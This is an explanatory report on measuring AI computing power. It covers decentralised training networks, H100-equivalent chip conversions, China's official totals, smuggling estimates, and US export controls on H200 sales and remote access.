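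The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate the movements of proteins. At its peak it reached $2.43\times10^{18}$ FLOP per second. A training network that fast could do about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3. This estimate is optimistic because protein simulations need much less communication between computers than training does.

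The second is Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. Their machines can't train language models, but the same money could buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a training run of $3\times10^{27}$ FLOP. Miners invest because they earn bitcoin, so a training network would need to offer its participants a comparable source of income to reach that size.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that the largest training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It also estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at $9\times10^{17}$ FLOP per second, 300 times slower than the largest AI data centres. That estimate is probably ten times too high. The batch sizes and timings in Lidin and colleagues' paper imply about $8\times10^{16}$ FLOP per second for 20 servers, which also fits the 30- to 3,000-fold range. At that speed, the network was more than 3,000 times slower than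 the largest data centres.

Growth in 2026 has been far below the earlier trend. Keeping to the trend would have meant a run of about $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, twenty times Consilience's total, but Covenant-72B used less than twice as much as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B was smaller than either. This slow year makes a catch-up this decade look even less likely, though it doesn't prove that the trend has ended, since a single well-funded run could make up much of the difference. If frontier training has kept growing 5-fold a year, the gap is now several thousand-fold.

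### Rules based on large data centres

Many proposals for regulating AI depend on governments knowing who has enough chips to train a frontier model. Large data centres are easy to find, and few companies can afford them. A training run pooled over the internet may have no large site to inspect and no single owner of the hardware, so rules enforced only through large data centres would miss it. Epoch AI concludes that such runs reduce the reach of these rules, and that the reduction gets larger as the runs grow.

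Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears about decentralised training are overstated. They say only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even across several sites. Governments could monitor those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. This argument is strong for companies that spread a run over their own sites, but it applies less directly to thousands of small owners. However, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that training a frontier model on ordinary computers is almost impossible.

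The runs so far have not been hidden either. Pluralis published a live dashboard and could have stopped its run by switching off its own machines. Covenant-72B depended on servers with eight or more B200s and on a commercial storage service, so a government could have identified companies to approach. A network with no central operator would be harder to stop. Nous Research wants Psyche to become fully decentralised and resistant to censorship, and considers it a benefit for models to be outside any one organisation's control.

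Smaller runs could still matter if training a model with dangerous abilities comes to require less computation. Epoch AI expects better algorithms and hardware to keep models trained over the internet from falling very far behind. Reinforcement learning adds uncertainty because so much of it can run on scattered hardware. Someone could also start from a strong open model and avoid most of the computation needed for pretraining. Erdil thinks it is too early to tell how far reinforcement learning will weaken the link between advanced AI and large, visible sites.

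## Comparing different chips in one unit

Analysts estimating a company's or country's computing power must add up chips of very different speeds. China's stock includes several generations of Nvidia chips, slower versions such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, and Chinese designs such as Huawei's Ascend. A plain count would treat Nvidia's B200 and the H20 as equal, although the B200's rated speed is about 17 times the H20's.

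The usual solution is to convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain the version that Epoch AI uses:

$$\text{H100e per chip} = \frac{\text{the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second}}{\text{the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second}}.$$

The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* confirms is a "dense" rating. Vendors often also quote a "sparse" rating, usually twice as high, but chips reach it only when half of the numbers in a matrix are zero and can be skipped. At 16 bits, the precision Meta used to train Llama 3, the H100's dense rating is 989 trillion. Most other recent chips also run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so their value in H100e is the same at either precision.

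### Converting individual chips

Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100. One H20 is therefore about 0.15 H100e, so it takes nearly seven H20s to make one H100e.

Huawei's chips are harder to convert. You et al. found 16-bit ratings for the Ascend 910B of 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant, and 8-bit ratings twice as high. A 910B is therefore worth between 0.28 and 0.40 of an H100. The first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 600,000 of these chips as 201,798 H100e, or 0.34 each. The lowest and highest ratings would give totals of 170,000 and 243,000 H100e.

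You et al. found no published 8-bit rating for the newer 910C, so they assumed it is about double the 16-bit rating, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. This gives 0.76 to 0.81. ChinaTalk's total for this chip works out to 0.77.

An "8-bit" rating can also refer to either whole numbers or floating-point numbers. Some chips process 8-bit whole numbers faster, but training generally needs floating point. Google's TPU v5p, for example, is worth 0.46 of an H100 by its 8-bit whole-number rating but 0.23 by its 8-bit floating-point rating. For 16-bit training, the right value is 0.46.

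### What peak speed leaves out

A chip's rated speed does not measure its memory. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that the H100 and H200 contain the same processor, so both count as one H100e. But the H200 has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB, and the memory is faster, which makes it better at serving models.

The unit also leaves out the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's H800, an early export version of the H100, has the same arithmetic speed but much slower connections to other chips, and ChinaTalk counts it as a full H100. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism for V3 because of those slower connections. Huawei's chips have a similar weakness. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the bandwidth of the custom network that links Huawei's 910Cs at less than half that of Nvidia's NVLink.

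Software and reliability affect how much of a chip's rated speed a developer can use. Nvidia's CUDA software had a twelve-year head start on Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers say crashes often and is poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman report that many Chinese teams therefore serve models on Huawei's Ascend chips and save their Nvidia chips for large training runs. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's totals don't subtract chips that have burned out.

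Measured speeds would be a better basis for comparison, but few exist, and they are easy to misread. Blablová and Rahman cite a test by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. They multiply this by the H100's rated speed and get 593 trillion 16-bit operations per second, nearly 80% of the 910C's own rating. But they also say that H100s reach only 700 to 750 trillion in practice. If DeepSeek compared two measured speeds, which seems the more natural reading, the 910C reached only 420 to 450 trillion. It would then count as 0.6 of an H100 instead of 0.77, and ChinaTalk's 650,000 910Cs would come to 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

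H100e also measure the capacity of chips, regardless of how much of it is used. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's AI work needs at least 558,000 H100e. It then assumes that 20% of the whole fleet's capacity is in use, which gives a national stock of 2.8 million H100e. If 40% were in use, the same work would imply a stock of 1.4 million.

### The H20 and serving

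The H20 is the clearest example of a chip that is more useful than its H100e rating suggests. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed but gave it 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB per second, compared with 3.35 TB per second for the H100. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving models, despite its rating of 0.15 H100e.

Whether that is true depends on how many texts the chip generates at once, because it can read the model's parameters once for all of them. An H100 takes 19 milliseconds to read the parameters of the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and an H20 takes 16 milliseconds. The H20 needs about 0.43 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token at its 16-bit peak, and it can do this while it reads. The H20 is therefore about 20% faster when generating only a few texts at once.

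At 44 texts, the H20's arithmetic takes 19 milliseconds and the two chips are level. At 295 texts, the H100 still needs only 19 milliseconds per token, while the H20 needs 127. The same H20 can thus be worth 1.2 H100s or 0.15. (This leaves out the stored keys and values, which the chip also has to read. They favour the H20 when texts are long.)

The table applies both extremes to the three most numerous chips in ChinaTalk's count. The last column values each chip by its memory bandwidth relative to the H100's, using Blablová and Rahman's figures of 1.6 TB per second for the 910B and 3.2 for the 910C.

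| Chip | Number in China | H100e by peak speed | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,785,000 |
| Huawei 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 287,000 |
| Huawei 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 621,000 |
| Total | 2,745,000 | 924,000 | 2,693,000 |

The total nearly triples when measured by memory bandwidth instead of peak speed. Huawei's chips provide three quarters of this computing power by peak speed, while the H20s provide two thirds by memory bandwidth. The total for a fleet of H100s and B200s would hardly change, because a B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s by speed and 2.4 by memory bandwidth. China's disadvantage against such a fleet therefore looks considerably smaller for serving than for training.

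Comparing chips by memory bandwidth alone overrates the H20 for serving, though. A model processes all the tokens in a user's prompt together before it answers, and arithmetic speed matters most at that stage. Arithmetic speed also matters more when busy services with enough memory generate many texts at once. A realistic weight for serving is somewhere between the two columns, depending on the model and its users.

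*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) describes Epoch AI's separate measure for inference, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The choice of measure also makes a large difference to growth rates. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for "agentic" inference, which means running models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same period.

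### China's official totals

Chinese officials publish national totals in exaflops (EFLOPS), where one exaflop is $10^{18}$ operations per second. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the end-of-March figure that Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced in April 2026. "Intelligent computing power" is the official term for AI computing power.

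The ministry's statement, which China News Service (2026) carried, specifies FP16, or 16-bit floating point. The conversion therefore has to use the H100's 16-bit rating:

$$\frac{1{,}882\times10^{18}}{989\times10^{12}} \approx 1.9\ \text{million H100e}.$$

Dividing by the 8-bit rating, which is the one in the definition of the unit, would wrongly halve the answer.

It is unclear from the statement whether the ratings are dense or sparse. If they were all sparse, the total would be only 0.95 million H100e. Dense ratings seem more likely, because ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100e of chips inside China. The comparison is rough, though, because a quarter of ChinaTalk's figure is smuggled chips, which an official count might miss.

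The ministry gives the total alongside the number of server racks in use in China's computing centres, so the total presumably covers installed hardware and leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The total has kept rising since March. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the figure for the end of 2025, which comes from another agency, the National Data Administration. Zhou and Tang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) and Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026) report the ministry's later figures of 2,185 and 2,592 EFLOPS.

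| End of | Exaflops | Million H100e, if dense 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 |

Some of the growth may come from better counting. Zhou and Zhao report a rise of 146% in the year to September 2026, which puts the total for September 2025 at about 1,054 exaflops. To reach 1,590 by December, the total would have had to grow 51% in one quarter, compared with 16% to 19% in each quarter since. Companies may have installed an unusual number of chips in late 2025, or the two agencies may count differently. The ministry has also set up an automated system to monitor computing centres, which could be counting machines that were missed before.

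The official figures also add together centres of very different usefulness. CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, says in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that pretraining a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. It considers centres of around 100 petaflops (a tenth of an exaflop) suitable for fine-tuning, serving and training smaller models. Such a centre has the rated speed of only about 100 H100s, so ten thousand of them would add 1,000 exaflops to the national total, but none would be fit for a frontier training run. CAICT also found that usage varied widely between centres, and said that those built by local governments or state-owned companies in particular needed to deliver more value.

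### The Top500 comparison

The April figure of 1,882 exaflops led to reports that China had a huge hidden stock of computing power. *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, compared that figure with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. A ratio of 6,000 implies that those entries total about 0.3 exaflops.

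The article warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The Top500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a test that uses 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, while the Chinese total adds up chips' 16-bit ratings. America's El Capitan, first on the list at the time, scored about 1.8 exaflops. It has roughly 44,500 AMD chips, each with a 16-bit rating of about 980 trillion operations per second, so the Chinese method would count it as 44 exaflops, 24 times its Top500 score.

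According to the article, converting the Chinese total to the Top500's standard would give 120 to 230 exaflops. That is probably still far too high, because many AI chips are very slow at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers but only about 1 trillion with 64-bit ones. China's 1.5 million H20s would therefore add about 220 exaflops to the official total but only about 1.5 exaflops to a total measured in 64-bit operations.

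The ranking also covers only machines whose owners submit results. Its co-founder Jack Dongarra said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced systems, so China may well have faster supercomputers than the list shows. But most AI data centres in every country are missing from the list. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the computing power of a million H100s, or about 989 exaflops at 16 bits, which is 550 times El Capitan's score. The article's method would therefore give the United States an enormous "dark" pool too, much of it at one campus.

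## Estimating how much computing power each country has

No country publishes a full list of its AI chips and their users, so analysts estimate the totals from company accounts, customs records, satellite images and criminal cases, and convert the results into H100-equivalents. Recent estimates imply that the United States has seven or eight times as much AI computing power within its borders as China. The ratio falls to about five if China's total includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

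### Sales and ownership records

Estimates usually start from chipmakers' revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is most reliable for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing products and has disclosed some of its shipments. It is least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips, where Epoch AI depends on indirect evidence and a few analysts.

Nvidia's H20 shows how the calculation works. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of the chips. At about $12,000 per chip, the price implied by ChinaTalk's count, that is 1.5 million chips, or about 224,000 H100e. If the actual average price was 10% higher, the true chip count and H100e figure would both be about 9% lower.

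Epoch AI then uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to assign the chips to owners. By the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of this computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. With xAI's share of roughly 3%, six American companies held about three quarters. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e bought legally or made domestically.

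Accounts show who bought a chip but often not where it is, and they give little information about who uses it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train and serve their models on.

### Customs records

In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of where chips end up, based mainly on customs records. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

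In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 何 (2026) explains that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of the world's supply has to leave the island. The method takes advantage of this bottleneck. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip must be about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

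Customs forms are also an imperfect source, because their categories cover ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and many chips cross several borders on the way to a data centre. Countries also record trade differently. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. If a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan and Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. Chips that Chinese companies make and use in China may never cross a border, so Epoch AI has to add separate production estimates for them.

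### Lists of known clusters

An older, often-quoted estimate is that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%. It comes from a list of known AI supercomputers in March 2025, which covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The shares are right only if the list missed about the same proportion of capacity in each country.

Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because information is scarce. That is sensible for the amount of computing power, but China's *share* can still be too high if the list missed a larger fraction of American capacity than of Chinese capacity. For example, if the true split was 72% to 10%, as in the customs estimate, a list that found 14% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity would show a ratio of five to one, the same as 75% to 15%. Part of the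 difference may also be real, since the American share has grown since March 2025.

### Satellite images

Some data centres are large enough that their capacity can be estimated from overhead imagery. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents.

Analysts first use the cooling equipment in the images to estimate how much electricity the computers can draw, because nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. They then check whether each building is running. A satellite camera captures different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. Cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers also suggest that a building is running. Finally, the analysts work out which chips Huawei probably installed and how much computing power those chips deliver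 per watt.

| Date | Newly operating building | Site's electricity for computers | Site's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

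The last row shows how much a projection depends on assumptions. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes they will be Huawei's Ascend 950DT and that Huawei will fill 76% of the space, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding data centre zone. The resulting 76,000 chips would add only 37,000 H100e, because each is equivalent to about half an H100.

Horinger currently has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site. It needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e for its computers alone, while Colossus 2 probably needs around one kilowatt, including cooling. Huawei can make up for slower chips by installing more of them, but its electricity bill rises accordingly.

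Images can't show what is inside the racks, and estimating a country's total computing power this way requires finding every site. Horinger's 81,000 H100e are less than 5% of the chips that ChinaTalk counts inside China. The method is much better for estimating the size of one site, which matters for a single training run.

### Chips that entered China against American rules

Export records and company accounts can miss chips smuggled into China in breach of American rules. Epoch AI estimates the number of these chips in two ways, one starting with chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other with chips on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip must belong to both groups, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

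For the first, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e.

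Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and allows that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have. It also reduces the total by about 20% to account for inaccurate reporting. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others gives about 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the 20% reduction.

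These are only the cases that came to light. To estimate the total, Epoch AI divides by the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that journalists or investigators have found:

$$\text{total} \approx \frac{153{,}000}{\text{detection rate}}.$$

| Detection rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's full simulation repeatedly draws random values for all the uncertain inputs. It gives a median of about 530,000 H100e for this side, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the rough calculation gives almost the same range, so the other uncertainties hardly matter by comparison.

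There is very little evidence about the detection rate. Epoch AI's central value of 25% draws on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either. The report gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. With an upper limit of 60%, the lowest estimate in the table would be about 255,000.

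The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips would give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to roughly 146,000. A few very large vendors could push the total much higher. For 2024 and 2025 together, this estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e in the simulation and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

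The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gave more weight to the first estimate, but the result is closer to the second because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from them raises the median. The combined range is also narrower than that of either estimate, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent.

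ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total has 23% more chips but 47% more computing power, because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. The two estimates aren't independent, since both borrow from earlier work by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Such estimates can also change quickly. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

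Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This estimate covers one route, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

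Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects of OpenAI's finished Abilene site, that is about 1.25 million H100e, nearly twice Epoch AI's median. But the estimate includes most of 2026, when Nanos and colleagues see at least $11 billion of suspicious trade. The servers in that trade have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far above that of an ordinary server, so they infer that many contain AI chips. Much of their data is private, so outsiders can't check the total.

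The dispute is now about how many Nvidia chips have ended up in China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to Congress in December 2026 that some had.

### Adding up China's supply

ChinaTalk's 2026 count combines most of these methods. It adds the chips in China to those that Chinese companies can use remotely.

| Source | Million H100e | 90% range |
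|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Smuggled | 0.45 | 0.19 to 1.35 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.10 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60 to 1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8 to 4.8 |

H20s provide nearly half of the legally bought computing power. Huawei provides 78% of the Chinese-made computing power, and most of the rest comes from Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu. Alibaba has sold about 470,000 chips, but they amount to only 70,500 H100e.

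Huawei's total of 0.70 million H100e is well above the 0.44 million that Nvidia sold to China legally. But nearly all the smuggled chips are also Nvidia's, and including them raises Nvidia's total to about 0.89 million, more than Huawei's.

The overall range is probably too wide for the 90% confidence ChinaTalk attaches to it. It is almost exactly what one gets by adding up the four lowest values and the four highest, but all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low, or far too high, at the same time. If their errors are independent, a 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. (Errors in the four ranges themselves could of course make the true uncertainty larger.)

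ChinaTalk also estimated China's computing power from the work its chips have to do. It estimated that serving AI models takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these, the largest identified part, while 300 million casual users need only about 1,000. Surveillance, military and miscellaneous uses account for another 45,000, the figure that Nick Corvino, who made the estimate, trusts least. Because chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, this work requires 431,000 H100e.

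For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and added half again for suspected underreporting. He then estimated how much training all of China's developers do, and arrived at 298 million H100e-hours a year, equivalent to about 70 runs of that size. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours, so

$$\frac{298\ \text{million}}{2{,}336} \approx 128{,}000\ \text{H100e}.$$

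In Corvino's estimate, serving and training together use 558,000 H100e. He assumes that 20% of the fleet is operating at any moment, so he divides by 20% to get a total fleet of 2.8 million H100e, the same as the supply-side count.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or between training runs, and dividing by 20% counts much of that idle time again. The chips actually working at an average moment are the 237,000 that serve users plus 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year). If 20% of the fleet is operating, the total is then

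$$\frac{237{,}000 + 34{,}000}{0.20} \approx 1.4\ \text{million H100e}.$$

Corvino considers any share from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives 0.9 to 2.7 million on this corrected basis and 1.9 to 5.6 million on his own. These ranges are so wide that almost any reasonable supply-side total would have been compatible with them.

### Location, ownership and access

A chip that an American cloud company owns in Malaysia and rents to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by access. Location determines which government can inspect the machines or cut their power, and ownership determines who can sell them or choose the customers. Access is the best guide to which AI models a country's developers can train and serve now.

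The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, or 15 million of 20 million H100e. The table compares this estimate with different versions of ChinaTalk's count.

| What counts as China's | Million H100e | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China | 1.8 | 8.3 times |
| Also rented chips, low estimate | 2.4 | 6.2 times |
| Also rented chips, central estimate | 2.8 | 5.3 times |
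| Also rented chips, high estimate | 3.6 | 4.1 times |

These ratios count the chips located in the United States against the chips Chinese companies can use, so chips in the United States that Chinese companies rent count for both countries. Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can also legally build their own data centres in the United States and use them from China. If all the rented chips in the central estimate were in the United States and counted only as Chinese, the ratio would fall from 5.3 to 4.9.

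Counting computing power by owner gives much the same result as counting it by location. The six large American owners together had nearly 15 million H100e, some of it abroad. Other American companies own additional computing power, so American companies have at least eight times the 1.8 million H100e inside China.

Rented computing power is the largest part of China's supply, and the estimate for it has the widest range. ChinaTalk built this estimate from known projects, the most important of which is a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and then added an allowance for unknown ones. The four major American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their chips serves Chinese customers. ChinaTalk expects many of the rented chips to be far more powerful than the Nvidia chips China has bought legally or the chips it makes itself.

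Network delays seem unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from doing large training runs inside a single overseas cluster, although ChinaTalk cites them as a reason for doubt. The chips exchange data over the local network, while the developer in China sends instructions and receives results, for which a delay of a tenth of a second is trivial. Moving large or sensitive datasets abroad is probably a greater obstacle.

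Rented chips are also the easiest for China to lose. A foreign government can stop a cloud company from serving Chinese customers, but it has little control over chips already in China.

### Other countries

The customs estimate leaves about 18% of AI computing power for the rest of the world. That share of the end-of-2025 total is around 3.6 million H100e, twice what ChinaTalk counts inside China. It is spread over many countries, though, and American companies own part of it. If all the computing power that Chinese companies rent were in these countries, it would take up more than a quarter of their capacity.

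Some of the overseas sites are large by Chinese standards. If the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites have the same mix of models as the missing ones, they amount to about 190,000 H100e, more than twice Horinger's capacity.

### The flow of new chips

National totals go out of date quickly. According to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips from the latest 12 months make up

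$$1 - \frac{1}{2.5} = 60\%$$

of everything ever sold. A country that gets few new chips for two years would therefore lose most of its share, even if every old one kept working.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei plans much faster chips, but American export controls restrict the most important ways of scaling up production. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese-made chips as cornering the Chinese market, which they can do while remaining a small part of world output.

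China's official total gives a somewhat better impression of its growth. It rose by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. If the world's stock started at 20 million and grew 2.5-fold a year, it rose by about 20 million in the same period. China would then have installed roughly 5% of the new computing power from all sources, or less if part of its reported rise came from better counting.

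*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, includes a more optimistic case for Chinese production. The study compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforces its controls, the American advantage in 2030 is 17-fold with weak growth in Chinese production and fivefold with strong growth. Epoch AI's forecast is closer to the weak case. The difference between Rhodium's two cases depends largely on how many chips and how much memory Chinese factories can make, which outsiders don't know well.

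### H200 sales

Imports could add to China's stock much faster than Huawei does, but they depend on the US and Chinese governments. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to sell China the H200, which counts as one H100e, case by case. The licensing rule in the Federal Register limits a product's sales to China and Macau to half of its sales to American customers for use in the United States.

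In July, a senior American commerce official told Congress that only a very small number of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. According to James, each company's American licence covers up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten companies, so full use of such licences could have added up to 1 million H100e to the computing power available to Chinese companies, though far less of it would have been in China itself.

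AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October but had stopped shipments by November without explaining why. Beijing had also restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

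The sales and the stockpile are hard to reconcile. H100s cost $25,000 each in one of Epoch AI's smuggling cases. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sales, or the reported stockpile may be too large. If the 600,000 chips exist and Beijing lets them in, the computing power in China would rise by about a third from ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e, which excludes all H200 orders.

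The Institute for Progress argues that each H200 sold to China reduces American computing power by more than it increases China's. H200s use manufacturing capacity that could produce newer, faster chips that American companies are already waiting for. If the argument is right, stopping production of H200s for China would widen the American lead by giving the United States more computing power and China less.

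### The new rule on rented chips

New American export controls could also reduce the largest part of ChinaTalk's count. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is responsible for these controls, restricted the supply of chips to overseas data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the aim is to prevent companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

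Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the threshold, which is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 therefore scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{H100s}.$$

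About 300 B200s would reach the limit. Any cluster large enough to matter in a national count is far above it. Operators can't avoid the rule simply by dividing the chips among several buildings, because it adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and work as one.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one risk losing access to future chips, but this provision does not switch off the chips they already have. BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Nanos and colleagues report that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

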